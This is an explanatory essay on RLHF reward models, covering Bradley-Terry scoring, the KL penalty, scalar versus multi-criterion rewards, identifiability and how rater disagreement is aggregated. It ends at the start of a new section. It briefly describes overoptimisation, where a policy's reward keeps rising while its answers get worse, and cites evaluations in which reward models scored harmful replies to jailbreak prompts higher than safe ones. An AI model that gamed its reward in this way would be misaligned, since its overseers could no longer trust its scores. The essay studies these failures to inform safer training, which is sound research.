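# Why reward models for language models are hard to interpret and hard to control

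## How reward models work and what critics say is wrong with them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train a language model, adjusting it until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became famous in late 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

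Developers need a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but a letter of condolence has no such score. Still, people who couldn't define a good letter of condolence can usually tell which of two is better. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, based a research programme on such judgements. They proposed first learning from people's feedback what to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. One advantage they saw in separating these steps was that people who understand the reward function know what the system is optimising for. Critics of today's reward models doubt that anyone understands them.

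### From preference pairs to a number

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. Next they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them; InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, using another 31,000 prompts.

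The middle step uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label recording which answer a person (or, often now, another language model) preferred. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the data as independent examples. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

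To build the reward model, developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model of the first step. A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The developers swap this final layer for a much smaller one. It multiplies each number in the hidden state at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results:

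$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h the hidden state, and w and b the weights and constant that training adjusts. The sum is a single number, the scalar reward. Whatever the network has computed about the answer's accuracy or tone can affect the reward only through that sum.

No label tells the network what number an answer deserves. The labels record only which answer won, so training needs a rule that connects scores to wins. The usual rule comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for comparisons of any kind, and chess ratings rest on the same mathematics. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item A beats item B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is e raised to the power of the item's score, this becomes

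$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the loss is about 1.70. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be about 0.69 whichever answer the labeller chose.

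Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, with larger adjustments when the model was more wrong. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. For the pair above, the slope has size 0.18 if the model ranked the answers correctly and 0.82 if it ranked them the wrong way round. In both cases, training pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. Developers typically go through the data only once because further passes increase the risk of overfitting.

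This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. It also doesn't account for why the labeller preferred one response. If a labeller chose A because it was correct, and A was also longer, the loss falls by the same amount whether the network has picked up on correctness or on length. The loss usually leaves out the strength of the preference too, because most developers reduce their labellers' ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta tried to include it for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference, so that stronger preferences required a wider gap between the scores. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

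### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers do not simply maximise the score, though. The standard objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

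The first term is the average reward of the policy π. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, developers take answers that the policy now produces, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the frozen copy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If an answer has become 20 times more likely and the developers have set β to 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a reward of 2.0 to about 1.7. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy.

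The penalty exists because the reward model only imperfectly approximates human judgement. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Developers can also use the score without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, they have the language model generate several answers to a prompt, such as 16, score them all and show the user the top one. This doesn't change the language model's weights. It also needs only the order of the scores to be right, whereas the objective above also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because it weighs gains in score against drift. In filtering, developers generate many answers, discard those with low scores and fine-tune the language model to imitate the rest. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also covers methods that use the reward during generation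 to steer the choice of the next words.

### Where reward models stand in 2026

Developers now have alternatives to learned reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use checkable rewards, where a program runs tests, compares the result with a known solution or verifies a proof. Lambert sees checkable rewards as the main area of innovation in post-training (everything that happens after the initial training on bulk text), with preference training still used for style and for subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. The published recipes he describes fit that division. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained at length by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and its developers added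 preference-based reward models only in the final stage. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one; Kimi K3 was distilled from nine. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish full recipes, so it is hard to say how much of their training still relies on learned reward models.

For tasks that no program can check, researchers have turned to rubrics, which are written statements of the criteria for a good answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is typical: one model writes a rubric for the prompt and another judges the answers by it. In the basic form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out, a judge scores the answer on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum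 of those scores. (So the single number often comes back at the end, only now with a visible breakdown.)

Accounts differ on how far rubrics and written judgements have displaced the older kind of model. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), published four months later, still calls a model trained on Bradley-Terry preferences the typical approach. These accounts can both be true, since research trends often differ from common practice. Lambert says that generative models tend to be less accurate than existing reward models, and the figures in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) partly support him. Averaged over five benchmarks that test whether a model can pick the better of two answers, Skywork-Reward, a Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.5%. The paper's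 own generative model scored 75.1%, and DeepSeek-GRM, a generative model with twice as many parameters as Skywork-Reward, scored only 65.2%. But DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger general-purpose language model that costs much more to run on every answer, scored 86.4%.

### The two complaints

Critics object mainly to how hard reward models are to control and interpret, rather than to their accuracy. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing reward models often have both problems. They say developers train these models on narrow objectives, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, which limits their use on other tasks. They also argue that scalar outputs are hard to interpret without context. In their example, a user who sees a score of 0.6543 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't tell whether it measures helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some blend of the three. A raw Bradley-Terry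 score is even harder to interpret because it has no fixed scale. *R3* proposes a judge that takes any written rubric and explains the score it gives.

The first complaint conflates narrow training with a lack of user control. In their introduction, Anugraha and colleagues attribute limited controllability to narrow training. Later they attribute it to the lack of any way to introduce new criteria. ArmoRM, a reward model, predicts separate scores for several named qualities, but these are fixed at training time, so adding another requires retraining. Either fault can occur without the other. A model trained only on safety judgements could still let users adjust its strictness, and a model trained on every kind of task could give them no way to adjust it.

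Many other works make the same complaint. *CDRRM* criticizes the "inherent opacity" of scalar models, Shan and Shao give nearly the same two reasons for preferring rubrics, and Wu lists interpretability among the limitations of scalar rewards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these works use the complaint to motivate a remedy. But Wu also points out that scalar rewards are the most common kind because they are simple and suit reinforcement learning. An algorithm that has to decide whether one answer is better than another overall needs the separate considerations to be combined at some stage.

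### Interpretability and controllability

Testing these complaints requires tighter definitions than the critics give. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can find out which properties of an answer determine its reward and use them to predict the rewards of new answers. Controllability is the extent to which a person can change what the model rewards as intended, without changing the rest. The first definition is stricter than ordinary usage because it requires prediction. If a model gives a fluent explanation for every score but the explanations don't help anyone predict the next one, they add little interpretability.

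A reward model can be easy to interpret but hard to control, or the reverse. For example, a quirk in the training data might lead a model to score answers almost entirely by length. An engineer who plotted the scores against word counts would find a nearly straight line, and could then predict an answer's score without running the model. But if she wanted the model to stop rewarding length, there would be no setting she could change. She could collect pairs in which the shorter answer wins and train the model again, but training adjusts the whole network, so the retrained model may also give lower scores to answers that show their working.

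Suppose a reward model accepts a written instruction along with the prompt. Its owners add an instruction to mark down medical answers that leave out the maximum dose. When they test it on a few thousand answers, the scores of answers that omit the dose drop, while the others barely change. The next dozen instructions they try work just as well. By the definition above, they control the model well, but they can't explain why it gives one recipe for lentil soup 1.3 and another 0.9.

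## What a single score says and what it leaves out

If a reward model gives one recipe for lentil soup 1.3 and another 0.9, the gap of 0.4 has an exact meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the probability that a labeller prefers the first recipe is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. Dividing that by the 40% chance that she prefers the other recipe gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 0.4 again. The same holds for any two answers to one prompt:

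$$r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B) = \ln \frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{P(B \text{ preferred to } A)}$$

A difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds of preference. The 1.3 on its own has no such meaning.

### Why only the gaps count

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt x doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The constant can be different for each prompt.

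Less obviously, the best policy doesn't change either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the standard training objective, which is average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the probabilities don't change.

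For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with a score of 2.0 and B with a score of 0.5. The frozen copy writes A 20% of the time, and β is 1. The numerators are 0.2 × e^2.0 = 1.48 for A and 0.8 × e^0.5 = 1.32 for B, so the best policy writes A about 53% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change that percentage. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, which makes them less variable, but this shift is a convention that the labels don't determine.

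DPO, which has no separate reward model, relies on this freedom. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as β times the logarithm of π*/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues could drop it and train the policy directly.

Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If the better soup recipe gets 1.3 and an answer about inheritance tax gets 4.0, the tax answer is not necessarily a better response to its prompt. A reward model that scored every tax answer five points lower would fit the labels equally well and lead to the same best policy. A developer who filters out every response scoring below 1.0, whatever the prompt, may throw out good soup recipes and keep bad tax advice. For safety checks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that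 anyone who needs a calibrated level of confidence has to add a step that converts scores into probabilities.

Each prompt's constant is undetermined only because labellers compare answers to the same prompt. If they also compared answers to different prompts, such as a soup recipe and an answer about tax, the constants would no longer cancel, and enough such comparisons would leave one undetermined constant for the whole model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) recommend comparisons across prompts in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, though they do so because they expect training to become more effective.

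They also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is true for best-of-n sampling, but the standard objective needs more. Doubling both scores in the example, to 4.0 and 1.0, leaves the order alone and raises A's share from 53% to 83%. (Halving β would have the same effect.)

### What a gap measures

Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind reading a gap as log-odds. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each labeller perceives that value with a personal bias added, and picks the answer that looks better to her. Across labellers, the difference between a labeller's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. The 60% for the soup is then the share of labellers who would choose the first recipe. If the differences followed a standard normal distribution, a gap of 1.5 would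 mean 93% agreement instead of 82%. Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic curve to its better fit and easier mathematics.

The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably labellers prefer one to the other, which can be very different from how much better it is. If two answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, 99% of labellers might choose the clean one, giving a gap of 4.6. If one of two medical answers contains a dangerous dosing error that is easy to miss, only 55% might choose the other answer, giving a gap of 0.2. Reinforcement learning would then penalize the spelling mistake much more than the dosing error.

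The rule also forces score gaps to add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2, which predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry model, along with "scalar collapse", the compression of every dimension of quality into one number.

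### Different answers with the same total

A reward model might score answers by adding a helpfulness rating and an honesty rating, each from 0 to 3. Suppose a user asks for a job reference. One answer is a glowing letter full of invented achievements, which rates 3 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty. Another truthfully says only that the writer knows nothing about the applicant, which rates 0 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, so both answers get a reward of 3.

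The model therefore predicts that labellers will split evenly between the two letters. Training doesn't favour either one, and by the formula above the best policy writes them in the same proportion as the frozen copy did. Someone who sees only the 3 can't tell which letter received it, or whether it went to a mediocre letter that scored 1.5 for each quality.

This loss happens at the last step, when the model adds its two ratings together. Its developers could undo the loss by reporting both ratings with the total, as reward models with separate scores do. An ordinary reward model has no such ratings to report, because its final layer adds up thousands of unlabeled hidden-state values.

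### Weights that the data leave open

Information can also be missing before the model computes anything. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of correctness and length, and training has to find the two weights. In every pair of the training data, the preferred answer happens to be one unit more correct and one unit longer than the rejected one. The gap in every pair is then the sum of the two weights, so any weights with the same sum fit equally well. They give very different verdicts on a new pair, in which a correct short answer meets a wrong answer that is one unit longer:

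| Weights (correctness, length) | Gap in each training pair | Loss per training pair | Gap in favour of the correct short answer | Predicted preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.31 | +1 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.31 | −1 | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 50% |

Even one training pair with a correct short answer and an incorrect long one would help the reward model distinguish correctness from length. If a labeller chose the correct short answer, the loss on that pair would be 0.31 for weights of (1, 0) on correctness and length, 0.69 for equal weights and 1.31 for (0, 1), so training would move towards rewarding correctness. Adding a million more pairs in which the correct answer is also the longer one wouldn't have this effect.

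Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of possibilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how large that set is for several kinds of data. The paper treats a source of data as a function of the true reward. If two rewards would produce the same data, no learner can use that data to tell them apart. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward in the set leads to the same result.

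By this test, the constant c(x) is harmless if a developer only wants to train a policy, because every choice of constant leads to the same best policy. It does harm if she applies one cutoff score to all prompts. The undetermined weights on correctness and length do harm once the policy can write long wrong answers, because some choices of weights discourage those answers and others encourage them.

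Inconsistent labellers can reveal more than consistent ones. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, the data show the order but not whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C. If 73% choose A over B and 95% choose B over C, the gaps are about 1 and 3 under the Bradley-Terry model of labeller noise. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise determine the reward for everything that can happen. But their proof assumes that labellers compare every possible pair of behaviours many times, and that their inconsistency fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Skalse and colleagues doubt that real labellers behave this way.

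Each answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model on average. A reward model can't estimate an answer's score from a single win or loss, so it has to infer the score from features the answer shares with others. If length and correctness are correlated in those other answers, the labels don't determine which of the two the reward model will use.

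Skalse and colleagues conclude that when a reward is learned in one set of situations and applied in a very different one, it will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some patterns that fit the data over others. Their results concern reinforcement learning in general, not language models, but the lesson seems to carry over. A network that detects length more easily than correctness may well end up near the weights (0, 1).

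This problem predates preference data. In learning from demonstrations, where an algorithm infers an expert's goal from her behaviour, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers commonly address this by adding a term to the training objective. The added term singles out one reward, but that choice is made by the researchers rather than the expert.

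### The argument against the single number

Critics say that a scalar reward hides what the model values. Their argument needs the following steps:

1. A reward model returns one number for each answer.
2. Answers can be good or bad in several respects, so the number has to combine them.
3. Many combinations produce the same number, so nobody can work back from a score to the qualities behind it.
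4. Nobody can find out how the model combines them in another way either, because a network with billions of weights does the combining and people can't read it.
5. So nobody can tell what the model values.

The job references support the claim that nobody can work back from a score to the reasons behind it. Defenders of scalar rewards can accept this and still argue that an optimiser needs a single ranking. Training has to make some answers more likely at the expense of others, and a verdict of "more helpful but less honest" doesn't settle which answers to favour.

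In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver and three colleagues proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence as a whole. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), quote Silver and colleagues' view that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and object that many goals don't fit into a weighted sum.

One of their objections concerns balanced options. A third job reference, added to the two above, could be a cautious but usable letter that rates 1.4 for both helpfulness and honesty. A sensible person might well choose it. But if the weights add up to one, the balanced letter always scores 1.4, while one of the extreme letters always scores at least 1.5, so no weighting puts the balanced letter first. This is a limit of weighted sums, not of single numbers in general. Scoring each letter by the lower of its two ratings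 also gives one number, and the balanced letter then wins by 1.4 to 0. Neural networks can learn non-linear rules like this.

They also point to strict priorities, such as a rule that honesty always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. No single number can represent this rule if honesty varies continuously. But if both qualities are scored in whole steps from 0 to 3, ten times honesty plus helpfulness gives the ranking the rule requires. For reward models, this problem matters more in theory than in practice.

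Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, established exactly when a scalar is enough. Someone's preferences must meet four classic conditions:

- **Completeness:** of any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** her preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
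- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

A fifth condition governs how preferences carry over time. It matters when reward arrives step by step, but less when a reward model scores a finished answer once. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also found that the classic conditions were not enough for summed rewards.

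Completeness is the hardest condition to defend. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable, and that a scalar reward rules this out. If a labeller can't compare the dishonest letter with the unhelpful one and picks at random, her labels look just like those of someone who finds the two equally good. If the unhelpful letter is then made slightly more helpful, raising its total to 3.1, someone who was indifferent should now prefer it, but someone who couldn't compare the letters may still be unable to. The scores can represent only the indifferent person. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to be aware of what they give up by using scalar rewards, but don't conclude that they should abandon them.

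These objections narrow the claim that scalar reward is enough, but they don't show that training can do without a ranking. Vamplew and colleagues accept this, since the systems they propose receive several rewards and then use a utility function to trade them off. They disagree with Silver mainly about where to combine the rewards. If the system receives the rewards separately and combines them afterwards, its owners can change the trade-off when their priorities change. After a bad decision, they can also check which objective was sacrificed for which. With a scalar reward, Vamplew and colleagues argue, the only available explanation for an action is that it maximised the reward.

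### Which premise carries the weight

The output is one number because an optimiser needs a ranking, but that doesn't prevent people from knowing how the number was calculated. A university that admits students on 60% school grades and 40% entrance exam also ranks them by a single number. A rejected applicant can't tell from her total which part lowered it, but anyone can read the formula and see what the university values. The three toy models in the table are equally transparent. Each returns a single number, and weights of (0, 1) show that a model rewards length.

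Silver and his colleagues give an even simpler example, an agent that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. They suggest that it might develop wide-ranging intelligence in pursuit of pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues consider such an agent dangerous because it might pursue pebbles at the expense of everything else. That objection is serious, but the reward is still easy to understand.

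A reward model that returns several scores isn't necessarily easier to interpret than one that returns a single score. Suppose a model returns five scores, including 2.1 for honesty. Its users know the score's label, but they don't know whether a confident tone raises the score or whether admitting a mistake lowers it. They would have to work out what affects each of the five scores, just as they would with a single score.

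The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, the claim that people can't read the function that produces the score. Anugraha and colleagues don't separate this complaint from the one about the output. Their example of the score 0.6543 is about the output, while their remark that scalar models encode their criteria "implicitly and opaquely in their parameters" is about the function. Only the second gives a reason to think that nobody can tell what a reward model values. The lack of a breakdown in a single number is a smaller problem. A user can't spot the dishonest reference at a glance, and anyone who wants to know how much each criterion counts has to infer it by scoring many answers.

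## Four ways in which a training objective is narrow

Critics object to the narrow objectives on which developers train reward models, as well as to the models' opaque scores. The Bradley-Terry loss itself is general. It has no term for helpfulness or safety, and developers could use it to fit preferences about sonnets as readily as preferences about tax advice. Any narrowness has to come from the training data or from the way developers choose among the resulting models.

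A training objective is narrow when it covers only some of the criteria, people, tasks or tests that matter where the reward model will be used. Critics use the word for four faults. The data may cover too few criteria. A label may record a choice without the reason for it. A single reward function may have to represent people who disagree. Developers may pick their models with a test that measures too little. Fixing one fault may not help with the others.

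### Too few criteria

Anugraha and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness narrow objectives, by which they mean that the data cover too few criteria. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Yuntao Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two replies, judging them on helpfulness in about half of the comparisons and on harmlessness in the rest.

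The criteria were a little broader than their names suggest. Anthropic told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest, so honesty was part of what the "helpfulness" data measured. Bai and colleagues think this explains why their models became somewhat more honest.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tested what happens when a reward model learns only one of the two criteria. They trained one model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They gave each model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. They also checked how often each model agreed with the crowdworkers about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

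| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with crowdworkers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance, and the model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher about half the time. So the complaint is accurate for these models. Training on both kinds of data helped a lot, but the combined model still scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of comparisons. A harmful reply usually does what the user asked, which makes it more "helpful" than a refusal, and the combined data doesn't show which criterion each label was based on.

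Criteria can also be missing because of how developers generate the answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If the two answers in every pair take the same view, whether secular or religious, the labels can't show which view the raters prefer, however broadly the developers worded their instructions.

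Movva and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose developers gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's developers sampled answers independently from 21 language models, and those answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's developers asked a single model for four answers expressing "diverse values", and those answers differ in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. A reward model trained on PRISM would therefore have less chance to learn what people think about sustainability, even though nobody told PRISM's raters to ignore it.

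### A choice without a reason

Even a varied dataset usually stores only one choice per pair of answers. That choice carries at most one bit of information, however many considerations went into it, while separate verdicts on ten criteria could carry up to ten bits.

A defender could reply that such a label is broad, because raters who are asked only which answer is better overall can weigh accuracy, tone, tact and anything else they notice, including qualities that nobody thought to list in the guidelines. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". For example, a fixed list of criteria might well leave out what makes a letter of condolence good.

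Many criteria can influence a rater's overall preference, but the label doesn't record which ones did. One rater might choose an answer because it is correct, despite its rude tone, while another might choose an answer because it is polite, despite a mistake. In both cases, the dataset stores only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

Movva and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing reasons from seven widely used datasets. They converted both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses such a list as a few active features out of many, in this case about four out of 32 for each pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and described how the answers differed. Another language model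 applied each description to new pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't match the feature's activity. Finally, they estimated how much each remaining feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
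| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises actionable steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
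| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

A reward model trained on the Community Alignment dataset can learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, a rule few developers would write into their guidelines. PRISM's raters disliked both definite opinions and refusals to give an opinion, which suggests they wanted substantive but neutral answers. LMArena's users and Anthropic's crowdworkers had opposite preferences about refusals.

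These features only partly predict the raters' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average and an ordinary reward model scored 0.766, so they achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the study, reported that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because correctness might dominate the labels there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore describe raters' tastes more than raters' ability to spot mistakes. The features are also only correlated with the choices. Raters who seem to like bold type may instead like the well-organised answers that tend to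 contain it, although a reward model could learn to reward the bold type either way.

Part of the Community Alignment dataset has a better source of reasons, because the raters wrote down why they made their choices. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This supports their method and shows that developers can collect reasons, although the standard loss does not use them.

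In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal by compressing the labels into a short list of written principles. They suggest using such lists to identify annotators' biases. But anyone who works backwards from choices has to guess at the reasons for them.

### Many people, one function

A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who is asking or who did the rating. When raters disagree, training has to combine their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how it does so. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input, such as the rater's identity or, in Anthropic's combined data, the criterion the rater was applying.

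Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count. In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below her. For answers, it is the average probability that an answer beats the others in a comparison. Minimizing the loss makes the average win probability that the model predicts for each answer equal the answer's actual average in the labels. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so an answer that wins more often on average gets a higher score.

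The rule counts wins and ignores how much each win matters. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. Sixty of them are each better off by 1 unit with A, and the other forty are each worse off by 5 units with A. On average, B is better by 1.4:

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

If every rater picks the answer that is better for her, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. The gap would still be 0.41 if the forty raters who are better off with B stood to lose 500 units each.

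Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a few seconds, but some lower-income users may never learn how they could afford college.

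The Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are only two answers, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. Suppose the sixty raters rank the answers A, B, C and the forty rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%. If developers collect enough comparisons of all three pairs, the model will score B above A by about 0.3. Including C flips the order of A and B even though no rater has changed her mind about them.

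The sixty raters could return A to first place by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% while A's stays at 60%. Social choice theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, so a reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another. The example with 60 and 40 raters also assumes that everyone always chooses the answer that is better for them. If they instead chose with Bradley-Terry noise, the 60 raters would pick A about 73% of the time and the other 40 less than 1% of the time. A would win only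 44% of comparisons, and the model would score B about 0.24 higher, far less than the true average difference of 1.4. With 70 raters who gain 1 from A and 30 who lose 5, B would be better by 0.8 on average, but the model would still score A slightly higher.

Disagreement among raters doesn't always do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks answers by their average value to raters if raters' values scatter around that average in the same way for every answer. Training can get this order wrong when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, as with the Pell Grant. The average may also be the wrong target. It assumes that one person's units of benefit are comparable with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

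To address this, they have the reward model estimate a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single one. From this range they calculate how much of the variation in value comes from the answer itself and how much from hidden context. In one version of the method, the answer's share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the conflict even though the model was given no information that there were two criteria.

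They then scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range, so that a reply scored badly if it was bad by either criterion. Their most successful version scored the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of jailbreak pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Agreement on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the bottom 1%, since the same model did worse than the ordinary one (32.1%) when they used the average instead.

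### A narrow test

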